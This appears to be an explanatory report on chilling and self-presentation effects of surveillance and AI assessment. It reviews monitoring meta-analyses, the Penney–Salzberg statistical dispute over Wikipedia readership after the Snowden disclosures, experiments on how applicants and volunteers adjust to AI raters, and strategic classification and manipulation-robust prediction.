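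Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, compare monitored with unmonitored work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples covering 23,461 people and found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress and −0.01 with performance. A 2022 meta-analysis of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar found the same two correlations, along with slightly lower job satisfaction. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people, so the average effect is small. Neither meta-analysis found evidence that monitoring improves performance.

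An average near zero can hide opposite effects. In a 1995 experiment on data entry, Aiello and Kolb found that monitoring made skilled workers faster and less skilled workers slower. The meta-analyses also combine laboratory studies with workplace surveys. In workplaces, employers may monitor stressful jobs more, and monitored workers face real penalties. Most of the monitoring systems studied counted keystrokes or recorded calls without AI. The stress figure is therefore a reasonable starting point for an assessor, but it does not estimate the anticipatory effect of AI.

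### What carries over to ordinary life

Participants often guess what an experiment is about and behave as they think the researcher wants. A webcam icon in every round of a bargaining game strongly suggests to them that their responses to unfair offers matter. Tying payment to participants' choices helps, because pleasing the researcher then costs them money, but in Treiman and colleagues' first experiment it cost almost nothing. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise.

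Low stakes can bias results in either direction. Participants are probably more willing to give up money than they would be outside the laboratory, because some people who leave $1 in a box would not turn down a month's wages. They are probably also less afraid, because no ethics board would let a researcher threaten them with deportation or dismissal. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a percentage measured in a laboratory also holds in a workplace or a country.

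Besides changing what people believe about surveillance, a warning brings up the subject, which may make the next question seem more dangerous. Karpa's privacy assurance also brought up who might see the answers, but it had no effect. This is evidence against the idea that any mention of the subject silences people, although the assurance could have worried some respondents and calmed others, so that the effects cancelled out. A researcher studying AI could add a group that reads about human monitoring, to see how much mentioning AI adds.

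Some people in the comparison group may already believe what the message tells the other group. Suppose that believing an AI monitors a forum makes people write two fewer posts a month, and that an announcement raises the share of believers from 40% to 70%. The two groups will differ by only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 posts a month on average, so a reader might conclude that surveillance hardly matters. A researcher who has asked both groups what they believe can divide 0.6 by 0.3 to recover the effect of two posts, at least for the people whose minds the announcement changed. This calculation relies on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the announcement changed behaviour only through that belief. If the announcement also annoyed people who already knew about the monitor, and they posted less as a result, the estimate will be too high.

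Most of these experiments deliver one message and measure the response within minutes. Festic and colleagues came closer to everyday life by exposing 827 people to descriptions of data collection at 19 prompts over six weeks. The participants became less comfortable sharing opinions and looking for information online, so the effect does not depend on a single startling notice. However, people who feel less comfortable sharing opinions may still post them.

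An employer about to introduce an AI monitor could run a more realistic test by announcing it to different offices in a random order and counting the messages employees send, starting before the first announcement. The employees would face real stakes, and the test would measure their behaviour. However, offices still waiting for the announcement would no longer be a fair comparison if they heard about the monitor from the others.

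## Online reading before and after the Snowden disclosures

The first stories based on Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency (NSA) appeared on 6 June 2013. A Pew survey in 2014 found that 87% of American adults had heard at least a little about the government's collection of phone and internet data. Researchers could not randomly choose who heard the news, so they looked for changes in behaviour by comparing records of what people read and searched for before and after it broke. With this method, it is hard to separate the effect of the news from the effects of other changes at around the same time.

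### A trend with a break in it

An interrupted time series is a method that looks for a break in the level or trend of one series at the date of an event. For monthly page views, the model is:

views = a + b × t + c × A + g × s + error

The month, t, is numbered from 1 at the start of the study. A is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and s is 0 before the event and the number of months since the event afterwards. The starting level is a, the monthly growth before the event is b, the sudden jump at the event is c, and the change in monthly growth afterwards is g. A regression finds the values of a, b, c and g that best fit the actual counts. The counterfactual, a + b × t, is the trend from before the event, continued unchanged.

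Penney (2018), in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, applied this model to Wikipedia. He selected 48 English-language articles that matched the terrorism category in a list of keywords the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. They included "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", but also whole countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria. He collected the articles' monthly desktop views from January 2012 to August 2014, covering 17 months before June 2013 and 15 months from June onwards.

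To check whether people might be nervous about reading these articles, Penney recruited 415 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how likely each topic was to get them into trouble with the government and how private they considered it. They also rated how likely they would be to delete their browser history after reading about it, and to avoid it if they knew the government was watching. The average score was 2.15. The highest-scoring topic, "improvised explosive device", scored 2.86, below the scale's midpoint of 3.

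One article, "Hamas", had very large spikes in views during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014, so Penney reported results with and without it. For the other 47 articles, the regression gave a = 2,289,153, b = 41,421, c = −693,617 and g = −67,513. June 2013 is month 18, so the old trend predicted about 3.03 million views, and the sudden drop (c) was 23% of that. The drop was 31% with "Hamas" included, and 26% among the 31 articles that people rated most sensitive.

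Penney also wrote that views fell by 67,513 a month after June, but that number is the change in the trend. Views had been rising by 41,421 a month, so the new trend is a fall of about 26,100 a month. By August 2014, the fitted line is 47% below where the old trend would have put it. Surveillance is unlikely to have frightened away almost half the readers, and the 47% depends heavily on assuming that 17 months of growth would have continued for another 15.

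Page views in neighbouring months also tend to be similar, so 32 months of data contain less information than 32 unrelated observations. When Penney corrected for this, the estimated sudden drop shrank to 594,574 views, or about 20%, but remained statistically significant.

Desktop views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell, by 16% in June using the same method. Penney subtracted this from the drop in the terrorism articles, which left 7 percentage points for the 47 articles and 10 for the 31 most sensitive. This is a simple form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one. The 7 points are a much better estimate of a chilling effect than the 23% drop.

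### The same months on Google

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches from before and after June 2013 in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. They also drew on the Homeland Security keywords. Penney reports that they found a statistically significant 4% fall in searches for terms that would worry someone who knew about the NSA's surveillance.

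They used Google Trends, which reports a term's share of all searches, so a general dip in searching wouldn't look like a chilling effect, whereas a general dip in Wikipedia reading would look like one in Penney's raw counts. The 4% is therefore more comparable to his 7 points than to his 23%. Studying many countries also helps rule out purely American explanations, such as the dates of US school holidays. But the other countries are not an unexposed comparison group, because their newspapers covered the story too and the NSA's main targets were foreigners.

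Alan Salzberg, a statistician who examined Penney's work for the US government, noted that when Marthews and Tucker adjusted for more variables in one analysis, the fall was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The 4% figure is therefore less reliable than it appears on its own.

### When the fall began

Penney wrote his declaration as an unpaid expert for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. The foundation was suing the NSA over Upstream, a programme that intercepts communications as they cross the internet's main cables. The Justice Department hired Salzberg to review Penney's statistics, and the two exchanged four declarations between December 2018 and March 2019.

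Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, pointed out that views of the 47 articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, so the disclosures can't have caused the fall, which started before them. Looking at all 48 articles separately, he found that 35 had peaked before May, 2 in May and 11 later.

He was right about when the fall started, but most of it came later. *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019) reports that views fell by 294,820 (9%) between April and May, and by another 772,218 (27%) between May and July. So a little over a quarter of the fall from April to July came too early for the disclosures to explain it.

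The count of peaks is weaker evidence. One news story can push an article's readership to a record in any month, so a chilling effect doesn't require a peak in May. If the peaks had been spread evenly over the 32 months, 25 or 26 of the 48 would have come before June 2013. Instead, 37 did, which is consistent with people reading these articles less afterwards, whatever the reason.

Salzberg argued that a surge in reading caused by the Boston Marathon bombing on 15 April 2013 had distorted the model. A spike just before the break makes the earlier trend steeper, which makes the drop look bigger. "Ammonium nitrate", for example, had 138,363 views in April, against an average of 49,316 in March and May. Salzberg first said the Boston bombers had reportedly used the chemical, then acknowledged in his second declaration that they had not. The spike more likely came from an event neither expert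 mentioned. Two days after the bombing, a fertiliser plant that stored ammonium nitrate exploded in West, Texas.

Penney replaced the April figure with the average of March and May. Salzberg objected that this method is for correcting errors, and the April figure was real. Penney also tried leaving the article out, which is a cleaner approach. In his reply, he focused on the 23 most sensitive articles, whose views dropped by 31% in June. Without "ammonium nitrate" and "jihad", which had also spiked that spring, the drop was 25%, so the spikes exaggerated the drop but did not account for all of it.

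The two experts also tried moving the break. When Salzberg placed it in May, the estimated sudden drop was still 502,574 views, with a p-value of 0.006. This means that if there had been no real drop, one at least this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. With the break in April, the estimated drop was 195,022 views and the p-value was 0.30, so it could easily have been chance. Salzberg said the model could be made to "prove" a reversal in any of these months. This is true of the change in trend, which was statistically significant on all three dates, but not of the sudden drop.

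Penney responded by testing models that placed the break in March, April, May or June. He left out one month at a time, predicted it from the rest, and measured the error. For the total views of the 23 articles, the typical error was about 89,500 views with a June break, 100,300 with May and 108,100 with April. The June model did best in 46 of his 48 comparisons.

In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) replied that a third of these comparisons were duplicates, because a regression on total views and one on average views are the same model in different units. He added that leaving out single months is a poor test when neighbouring months resemble each other. Both criticisms are correct. June still fits better than the other three months, but the test can't show why, because none of the models accounts for seasonal variation.

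Salzberg's strongest objection is that testing for a break on 1 June without adjusting for the seasons counts part of the summer dip in views as a chilling effect. He found that views of the 48 articles were significantly lower in summer, and a Wikimedia representative testified in the same case that English Wikipedia has "a bit of a dip" then because people are out of school. Six of the 15 months from June 2013 onwards were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before.

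Penney answered that there was no reason to expect people to read less about terrorism in summer, which is hard to defend after his own side's testimony. He argued more convincingly in the same declaration that no other stretch of the study had such consistently low views as December 2013 to August 2014. Most of those months were not in summer. The seasons probably explain part of the sudden drop, but they can't explain why views were low the following winter.

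Daily counts could have settled much of this. A fall in the days after 6 June would suggest that the disclosures caused it, while a fall that began in mid-May or followed the end of term would suggest another cause. The website Penney used for his monthly totals also offered daily figures, but neither expert presented any.

### Adding up unlike articles

Salzberg also objected that Penney had added together articles with very different histories. None of the four most-read articles ("Pakistan", "Iran", "Nigeria" and "Afghanistan") showed a steady rise until May followed by a sudden drop. Penney replied that adding articles together is normal in this kind of study, because it averages out random changes in each one. He also said that Salzberg had picked four of the articles that people considered least sensitive.

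A bigger problem is that the less sensitive articles dominate Penney's headline result. Subtracting his figures for the 31 most sensitive articles from those for all 47 shows that the other 16 account for about two thirds of the predicted views. Views of those 16 dropped by 21% in June, compared with 26% for the more sensitive ones. If people were avoiding articles that might get them into trouble, "dirty bomb" should have lost far more readers than "Nigeria". The more sensitive articles did lose a larger share of their views, as a chilling effect predicts, but the gap is small and the estimates are imprecise.

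To look for a clearer pattern, Penney plotted the four articles with the highest scores: "improvised explosive device", "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "ammonium nitrate". The fitted line for each rises before June 2013, drops, and then declines. These articles are better suited to testing the theory than articles on four countries, but as Salzberg pointed out, their page views also peaked in April.

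The result also depends on which articles count as sensitive. Penney used 31 in his first declaration and 23 in his second, and Salzberg complained that Penney never explained the change. In the group of 23, the median article's views dropped by 28%. For the group of 31, Salzberg's figures imply a drop of only 16%, which is not statistically significant and is about the same as the drop for Wikipedia as a whole. Salzberg also noticed that "recruitment" and "fundamentalism" had identical views in 30 of the 32 months, which must be a copying error. Without those two articles, the drop becomes 18% and is statistically significant. Because the conclusion changes this much with the choice of articles, the rule for choosing them should be fixed in advance.

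Salzberg's argument that adding up the articles' views exaggerated the certainty of the result is less convincing. Fitted to the average of the 47 articles, the model gives a drop of 14,758 monthly views per article, with a standard error of 3,290. When Salzberg fitted it to each article's monthly counts separately, the drop was the same, but the standard error rose to 8,343 and the result was no longer statistically significant. However, he treated lasting differences in popularity between articles, such as "Pakistan" and "dirty bomb", as random noise. In his own follow-up test, differences between articles accounted for 93% of the variation that the model had left unexplained. Giving each article its own starting level would reduce the standard error to roughly 2,300. That figure would be too low, since one news story can affect several articles at once, but it shows that most of the extra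 uncertainty came from differences in the articles' popularity.

Salzberg also objected that only half of the monthly counts fell inside the 95% confidence band on Penney's graph, and he mistakenly said that about 95% of them should. A confidence band around a fitted line shows how uncertain the line's position is, and individual months often fall outside it even when the model is correct.

### The comparison articles

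Penney ran the same regression on three other groups of articles: 25 that matched Homeland Security's keywords for security agencies, 34 that matched its keywords for infrastructure, and 26 of Wikipedia's most popular articles from 2012 to 2014. None of the groups showed a statistically significant drop in views in June 2013, and he concluded that general changes on Wikipedia couldn't explain the fall in views of the terrorism articles.

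Salzberg replied that a good comparison group would have had the same trend in views as the terrorism articles before the disclosures, and that none of these groups did. Views of the terrorism articles were rising, views of the infrastructure articles were falling, and the other two groups had no clear trend. One of the popular articles was "Deaths in 2012", which had around 2 million views a month that year and almost none afterwards. Penney answered that identical groups are rarely available and that, by textbook standards, a related group is acceptable.

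The model fits a separate trend to each group, so different trends don't automatically invalidate the comparison. A more serious problem is that two of the three groups are too erratic to show whether anything happened. The table below shows the estimates from Salzberg's rerun of Penney's regressions, each divided by the number of views that the group's earlier trend predicted for June 2013.

| Series | Sudden change in June 2013 | 95% confidence interval |
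|---|---|---|
| 47 terrorism articles | −23% | −33% to −12% |
| 31 most sensitive of these | −26% | −39% to −12% |
| English Wikipedia, desktop | −16% | −23% to −9% |
| 25 security articles | −3% | −30% to +24% |
| 34 infrastructure articles | −2% | −18% to +13% |
| 26 popular articles | −7% | −29% to +15% |

Views of the security and popular articles could have fallen by 23%, as views of the terrorism articles did, and the test would still have shown no significant drop. Only the infrastructure articles give real evidence of a difference from the terrorism articles, and even their views may have fallen as much as Wikipedia's overall.

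The site as a whole is the most useful comparison because its traffic is so steady. Penney listed it among his comparison series and wrote that none of them showed the same effects as the terrorism articles, but in his first declaration he had reported a significant drop and a significant change of trend for the whole site. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, traffic to the 47 terrorism articles fell 7 points more than traffic to the whole site, with a 95% confidence interval from −5 to 19. The interval includes zero, so this comparison doesn't establish a chilling effect, but it doesn't rule out a fairly large one either.

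### Whether the effect lasted

Salzberg extended the series with figures from July 2015 to November 2018 and found that average views were often about as high as in the peak months before the disclosures. Penney noticed that the new figures, unlike the old ones, included views from phones. Salzberg then scaled up the old figures using the share of all Wikipedia views that came from phones. After this adjustment, which he described as rough, views in 2015 and 2016 were still at or above their earlier level.

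The correction also revealed a weakness in the original study. Salzberg calculated that the share of views from phones rose from 12% in January 2012 to 32% in August 2014. Even if people had read as much as before, desktop views would have fallen by almost a quarter, from 88 to 68 in every 100. This shift was gradual, so it can't explain a sudden drop in June, but it could explain part of the decline afterwards.

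The later figures still don't prove that the chilling effect was temporary or that there never was one. Reading about terrorism surged around major attacks in Europe and the United States, including those in Paris in November 2015, and it might have surged more without the disclosures. Salzberg himself argued that the 2011 keyword list was out of date. It left out Islamic State, whose article averaged more than 600,000 views a month from July 2015, more than any of the 48 articles. If interest had moved to newer topics, neither a decline in views of the old articles nor a recovery shows whether readers were afraid. More years of the same data can't settle this, because nobody knows how much people would have read without the disclosures.

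Salzberg's last objection was that nothing tied the fall to Upstream in particular. Snowden revealed many programmes at once, including British ones, and Penney accepted that a study of this kind can't isolate one of them. This mattered a great deal in a lawsuit about Upstream, but it matters much less to the question of whether news of surveillance changes what people read.

### What the courts decided

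In December 2019, the district court ruled for the government without a trial. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*, the judge found too little evidence that the NSA was monitoring Wikimedia's communications. He added that he would have had to dismiss the case anyway to protect state secrets.

In September 2021, the appeals court disagreed about the monitoring. According to a case summary by Midpage (2021), it held that public documents left a genuine dispute over whether the NSA was copying Wikimedia's traffic, but it still dismissed the case because of state secrets. It also rejected as speculative the claim that losing readers gave Wikimedia a separate right to sue. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

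The "speculative" ruling concerned whether Wikimedia had shown the kind of injury that lets someone sue. The summary mentions no ruling on the April peak, the seasons or the comparison articles, so the outcome doesn't show that the court accepted Salzberg's statistical arguments.

### Applying the method to news about AI

Suppose a university announces that an AI system will scan what students read in its online library, and an assessor wants to know whether they start avoiding certain subjects. The announcement has an exact date, which suits an interrupted time series. The rumour at the Environmental Protection Agency would be much harder to study this way, because managers passed it on gradually and any change in behaviour would be spread over several weeks.

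Before looking at any counts, the assessor should publish the list of subjects, the date of the break and the size of the fall in reading that would count as evidence. Students at another university could rate the subjects for sensitivity. The assessor would then test whether reading falls further for more sensitive subjects, using the whole range of ratings to avoid having to choose between 23 articles and 31. Penney's ratings were bunched between 1.7 and 2.9, so the list should run from harmless subjects to ones that would make students very nervous.

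Daily counts would show whether the fall began before the announcement. They need adjusting for weekends and the academic calendar. Quiet days tend to follow quiet days, so 300 days provide much less information than 300 independent observations. The counts should cover phones as well as computers, or a change of device will look like a change in reading.

The assessor would need several comparisons. Total library use would show whether reading had fallen generally, the same weeks in earlier years would show the effect of exams and holidays, and sensitive reading at a university without the scanner would show the effect of the news. The assessor should also check how large a fall each comparison could have detected. If a quarter of the readers in a comparison group could stop reading without the data showing it, then an apparently steady level of reading in that group is no evidence that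 nothing else changed.

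## How people change what they show to an AI assessor

Job applicants have to choose what to show an assessor, whereas a student who is nervous about a library scanner can stop reading about certain subjects. Goergen and colleagues, who surveyed the Equalture applicants, also ran twelve studies with 13,342 people to test whether the assessor affects how people present themselves. They found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to assess them, and called this the AI assessment effect.

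### More analytical for a machine

In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. A random half read that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the rest read that a person would. Without learning what the task was, participants rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" and "I would go by what felt good to me" on 7-point scales. Those expecting an AI averaged 6.00 on the analytical statements and 4.20 on the intuitive ones, compared with 5.59 and 4.82 for those expecting a person.

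People can agree with a flattering statement about themselves without giving anything up, so Study 4 made them choose. To get into a real research pool, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four come first and 26 if all four come last, so the midpoint is 18. The median sum was 18 among people who expected a person to judge the ranking and 16 among those who expected an algorithm. This is a small effect, equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

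People also try to impress human assessors, and these comparisons don't measure that. Study 3 therefore included a group who described themselves without any mention of assessment. Their average on the analytical scale was 5.42, against 5.60 for people expecting a human and 5.85 for people expecting an AI. Expecting an AI raised the score by 0.43 points, but 0.18 of that would have happened with a human too. An employer replacing human assessors with AI should expect a shift of about 0.25, and one introducing AI assessment where there was none before should expect about 0.43. The unassessed answers may also be inaccurate, since people flatter themselves even in anonymous questionnaires.

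Goergen and colleagues think people present themselves as more analytical to AI because they believe it values analysis more than feeling. Participants in Study 1 did believe this, but a correlation between belief and behaviour could have other causes, so the researchers tried to change the belief in two further studies. In Study 5a, some participants expecting an algorithm wrote down why their expectations of it might be wrong before they ranked the attributes. Their median score was 20, the same as for people expecting a human, while others expecting an algorithm had a median of 18 (lower scores are more analytical). In Study 5b, some participants read that it was "a misjudgment" to think algorithms could not process emotions and intuition, and wrote a reason why algorithms might be able to. Their median was 21, which was less analytical than the human group's 20.

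The belief clearly matters, but the writing exercises probably did more than correct it. In a separate pretest, the Study 5a exercise closed only about half of the gap in belief between the AI and human groups, yet in the main study it closed the whole gap in behaviour. The Study 5b exercise made beliefs about the two assessors equal, but the gap in behaviour reversed. People who have just argued that an algorithm values intuition may take the exercise as a hint about what to show it. That would violate the exclusion restriction, because the exercise would affect behaviour other than by changing the belief. Many people also quit rather than write, with 196 dropping out of the writing group in Study 5a, compared with 27 and 28 from the other groups.

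### Who gets selected, and whether real applicants do it

In their hiring simulation, Goergen and colleagues set a cut-off of 6 on the 7-point analytical scale and found that 27% of all participants would pass only with an AI assessor. Petrova's article gave this as a share of the people who passed. The 27% is hard to interpret without the share who would pass only with a human assessor. People's answers vary from week to week, so some would cross the cut-off in each direction even if the assessor made no difference.

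A fixed cut-off also exaggerates the effect on who is hired when an employer has a fixed number of jobs. If there are ten jobs and every applicant's score rises by 0.25 points, the same ten people are hired. The selection changes only if some applicants' scores shift more than others, so an assessor needs to measure both the average shift and how much it varies between applicants.

The researchers also tested real freelancers by posting two event planner jobs on Upwork, identical except that one used AI assessment and the other human assessment. Applicants rated how analytical they were from 1 to 7. The 278 applicants averaged 4.41 for the AI job and 4.02 for the human one (p = 0.042). However, freelancers knew who would assess them before they decided whether to apply, so the AI job may have attracted more analytical people without changing how anyone described themselves. The form also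 told applicants to "convince the artificial intelligence", a much blunter prompt than most employers would use. This result and the Equalture survey make it plausible that real applicants adjust how they present themselves, but the size of the effect outside experiments is very uncertain.

### Less effort for an AI rater

People may also decide that an AI isn't worth much effort. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity that fights hunger. The researchers randomly varied whether volunteers expected a group of people or an AI to rate their message, and whether they received performance pay. That pay was one cent for each point out of 100, plus $10 if the message was among the 20 best. The researchers secretly timed the writing. Nobody had received a rating yet, so any difference in writing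 time comes from what the volunteers expected.

| Average writing time in seconds | Human raters | AI rater |
|---|---|---|
| No performance pay | 294 | 287 |
| Performance pay | 336 | 313 |

The 7-second gap without pay could easily be chance, and the 23-second gap with pay is only weak evidence of an effect (p = 0.09). The result is clearer among volunteers who cared less about food shortages. When writing for an AI, they spent 36 seconds less without pay and 40 seconds less with pay, a reduction of 12–14%. The AI made no detectable difference among the more committed volunteers. Abel and colleagues had planned this comparison before the experiment, so they did not choose the subgroup because it showed an effect.

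The effect on quality is less certain. Human readers scored the messages from 0 to 100, and the less committed, unpaid volunteers scored 3.5 points lower when they expected an AI rater. Across the whole experiment, an extra 162 seconds of writing was associated with only about 2 extra points, so writing for 36 seconds less should have lowered scores by about half a point. Either these volunteers also tried less hard while they were writing, or chance enlarged the drop. As in Schlund and Zitek's experiments, there was no unassessed group, so the difference may have been caused by expecting a human rater rather than by expecting an AI.

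Volunteers expected the AI to give less weight to emotion. When asked what would earn a good rating, 38% of those with human raters and no pay chose emotional language and anecdotes over statistics or an equal mix. The share was about 7 percentage points lower with an AI rater. (The text of the paper gives 9.5 points, but that figure seems to come from coding the answers on a scale from −1 to 1.) Another group learned that the AI was instructed to judge how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable the message was. About half of this group chose emotional language, but they did not write for longer.

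This suggests that changing what people think an AI rewards may change what they show it without making them try harder. Volunteers also doubted that the AI could recognise a good message, rating its ability to do so about a point lower than that of human raters on a scale from 0 to 10. Among the less committed, unpaid volunteers, that doubt statistically accounted for about a quarter of the drop in writing time, and the rest remains unexplained.

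### When it pays to game a cut-off

The computer science paper *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, models people changing what they show as a game. A "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting people, and a "Contestant" then decides what to show. Changing from a person's real features x to the features they show, x′, has a cost c(x, x′). If acceptance is worth V, someone whom the rule would otherwise reject makes the change when x′ gets them accepted and c(x, x′) is less than V.

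Suppose an AI scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and there is one applicant with each whole-number true score. Those with a true score of at least 60 can do the job. The job is worth $1,000 to each applicant, and coaching that raises their score but not their ability costs $50 a point. Each applicant will therefore buy up to 20 points if that gets them the job, assuming those who would only break even also buy. If the firm announces a cut-off of 60, everyone from 40 to 59 buys enough points to reach it, and the firm hires 20 people who can't do the job.

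If the firm anticipates this, it can announce a cut-off of 80. An applicant with a true score of 59 would have to spend $1,050 to get a $1,000 job, so she gives up. Everyone with a true score from 60 to 79 pays for coaching. The firm hires exactly the right people, but 20 qualified applicants have spent a total of $10,500 on coaching that taught them nothing useful.

This solution works only because everyone pays the same amount to raise their score by a point. If coaching costs $25 a point, an applicant with a true score of 40 can afford to gain 40 points and pass. A qualified applicant with a true score of 65 who pays $100 a point can afford only 10 points, and fails. Real rules also use many features, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes finding the best rule as computationally intractable.

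### A model that changes its own data

Firms often don't predict how people will react to a rule. They introduce it, see how the people they hired perform, and retrain the model on the results. Suppose the firm in the example starts with a cut-off of 60, and a similar group applies each year. In the first year, 21 people show a score of exactly 60, and only one of them can do the job. The firm raises the cut-off to 61, so next year's applicants with true scores from 41 to 60 increase the score they show to 61.

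The firm keeps raising the cut-off by a point each year until it reaches 70. At 70, 11 of the 21 people who show exactly that score can do the job, so hiring them is better than rejecting them and the firm has no reason to raise it further. It keeps hiring 10 unqualified people every year. A cut-off of 80 would exclude them all, but the firm can't learn this from data gathered at 70, because applicants would behave differently at 80.

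*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of models whose use changes the data they are later trained on. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that arise while it is in use, as the cut-off of 70 is. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use produces, as with the cut-off of 80. The paper proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data change only slightly when the model does and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. If people react strongly, retraining may never settle.

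### Gaming and real improvement

In the example, coaching raised applicants' scores without making them better at the job. If it had taught them the work, some of the applicants the firm hired would have become qualified. The original model of strategic classification rules this out by assuming that whether someone deserves acceptance depends on their features before any changes. *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* drops this assumption and examines when a rule can get people to put effort into improving rather than gaming. Its main result is that if any reasonable rule can do this, so can a simple linear rule, which uses a weighted sum of the features.

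To tell real improvement from gaming, an assessor needs a measure of ability that the AI does not score, such as performance a year into the job. If scores rise and performance doesn't, people have probably been gaming the test. In the studies by Goergen and colleagues, people learned who the assessor was shortly before describing themselves, so they had no time to become more analytical. Over several months, someone who believes that AI assessors value analytical ability might take a statistics course, which would make a higher analytical score partly accurate.

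### The cost of gaming a phone app

Whether people game a rule depends on how difficult or expensive it is for them to do so. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in Kenya, where lenders use data on people's phone use to decide how much to lend them. The researchers built an app that collected similar data from 1,557 people in Nairobi and paid them each week. In control weeks, the payment did not depend on how people used their phones, which provided a baseline of unassessed behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered randomly chosen rewards for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

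Their model assumes that each extra action is harder than the one before. If m extra actions cost ½cm² cents and each earns a reward of β cents, the person gains βm − ½cm², which is largest when m = β/c. The researchers estimated c at 0.035 for sending texts, so a reward of one cent a text would produce about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls c was 0.48, so the same reward would produce about two extra calls. A reward for each action gives everyone a reason to do a little more, whereas a cut-off changes the behaviour only of people for whom reaching it is worth the effort.

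These figures are rough. Directly comparing weeks with different rewards gave 24.5 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16. The overall pattern is sensible, because texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) lists cost estimates for 64 behaviours. Some of the highest run into the billions, which can't be real costs and probably mean that people did not measurably respond. Changing behaviour was twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th, so the unequal costs in the hiring example are realistic.

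In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classed them as, for example, high earners. Björkegren and colleagues compared a standard rule with one that allowed for how hard manipulation is. The standard rule's typical error was $3.78 when it was hidden from participants and $4.64, or 23% higher, when they could see it. The adjusted rule's typical error was $4.13 when participants could see it, 9% higher than that of the hidden standard rule.

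Adjusting for manipulation helped, but the model predicted poorly how much people would game the standard rule. It had forecast an error of $7.78 once people could see the rule. Retraining was not a reliable substitute for the adjustment. In simulations, a standard rule retrained on manipulated data came close to the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The version that predicted intelligence ended up less accurate than before any retraining.

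### Responding to an imagined rule

Participants who couldn't see the rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. The standard rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts, but people trying to look like high earners made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts than in control weeks. Either change could be due to chance. But across all the rules, 61% of the estimated changes went against the rule when it was hidden, while 75% went in the rewarded direction when people could see it.

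In the Kenyan model, people who believe the reward for an action is b take b/c extra actions. If the true reward is β, they gain βb/c and spend b²/(2c). They come out ahead only if b has the same sign as β and is less than twice as large, so a person who is right about what the system rewards can still lose by overestimating the reward.

Job applicants' mistaken beliefs about what an AI assessor prefers can change who gets hired. Suppose a woman would normally rate herself 5 out of 10 for analysis and 7 for empathy. She thinks the AI prefers analytical people, so she gives herself 8 and 4. If the pass mark for each trait is 6, she now passes on analysis but fails on empathy, which she would otherwise have passed.

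| How the AI weights the answers | Score with her usual answers | Score with her changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% analysis, 30% empathy | 5.6 (fail) | 6.8 (pass) |
| 30% analysis, 70% empathy | 6.4 (pass) | 5.2 (fail) |

She has the same belief and changes her answers in the same way in both rows, but the change gets her the job in one and loses it for her in the other. An assessor who knows her belief and her changed answers, but not the AI's weights, can't tell which has happened. One who knows the weights and her changed answers, but not how she answers when she isn't being assessed, would see only a strong or weak candidate. Without asking about her belief, an assessor couldn't attribute the change to what she expected of the AI, since she might have changed her answers for a human too.

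It is not always easy to find out how an AI rater actually scores applications. Abel and colleagues gave GPT-4, the model behind their standard AI rater, the same scoring instructions as the human raters. Volunteers who expected it to use different criteria were therefore wrong about its instructions, but they could still have been right about its scores, because a language model may apply the same instructions differently than human raters do. An assessor can test this by submitting pairs of applications that differ in only one feature, such as analytical wording, and comparing the scores.

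People can respond to what they think an assessment is for, as well as to what they think its formula is. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, describes a study by Banerjee and colleagues of a census that asked about flat-screen televisions. The question led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, so that they would look poorer. No AI was involved, but the example shows that a single question can lead people to present themselves strategically.

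### What disclosure changes

Laws such as New York City's Local Law 144 and Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act require organisations to disclose that they use AI to assess applicants. If an employer discloses only that, applicants are in much the same position as the participants in Study 1, who had to guess what the AI would rate highly. The Equalture survey showed that saying nothing doesn't stop applicants from guessing either.

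Many employers say that an AI does the first round and a human makes the final decision. In Study 6, Goergen and colleagues used the ranking task to test this wording with 2,330 people. The median was 18 for an AI alone, 19 for both and 20 for a human alone, so mentioning a human alongside the AI reduced the shift but did not remove it.

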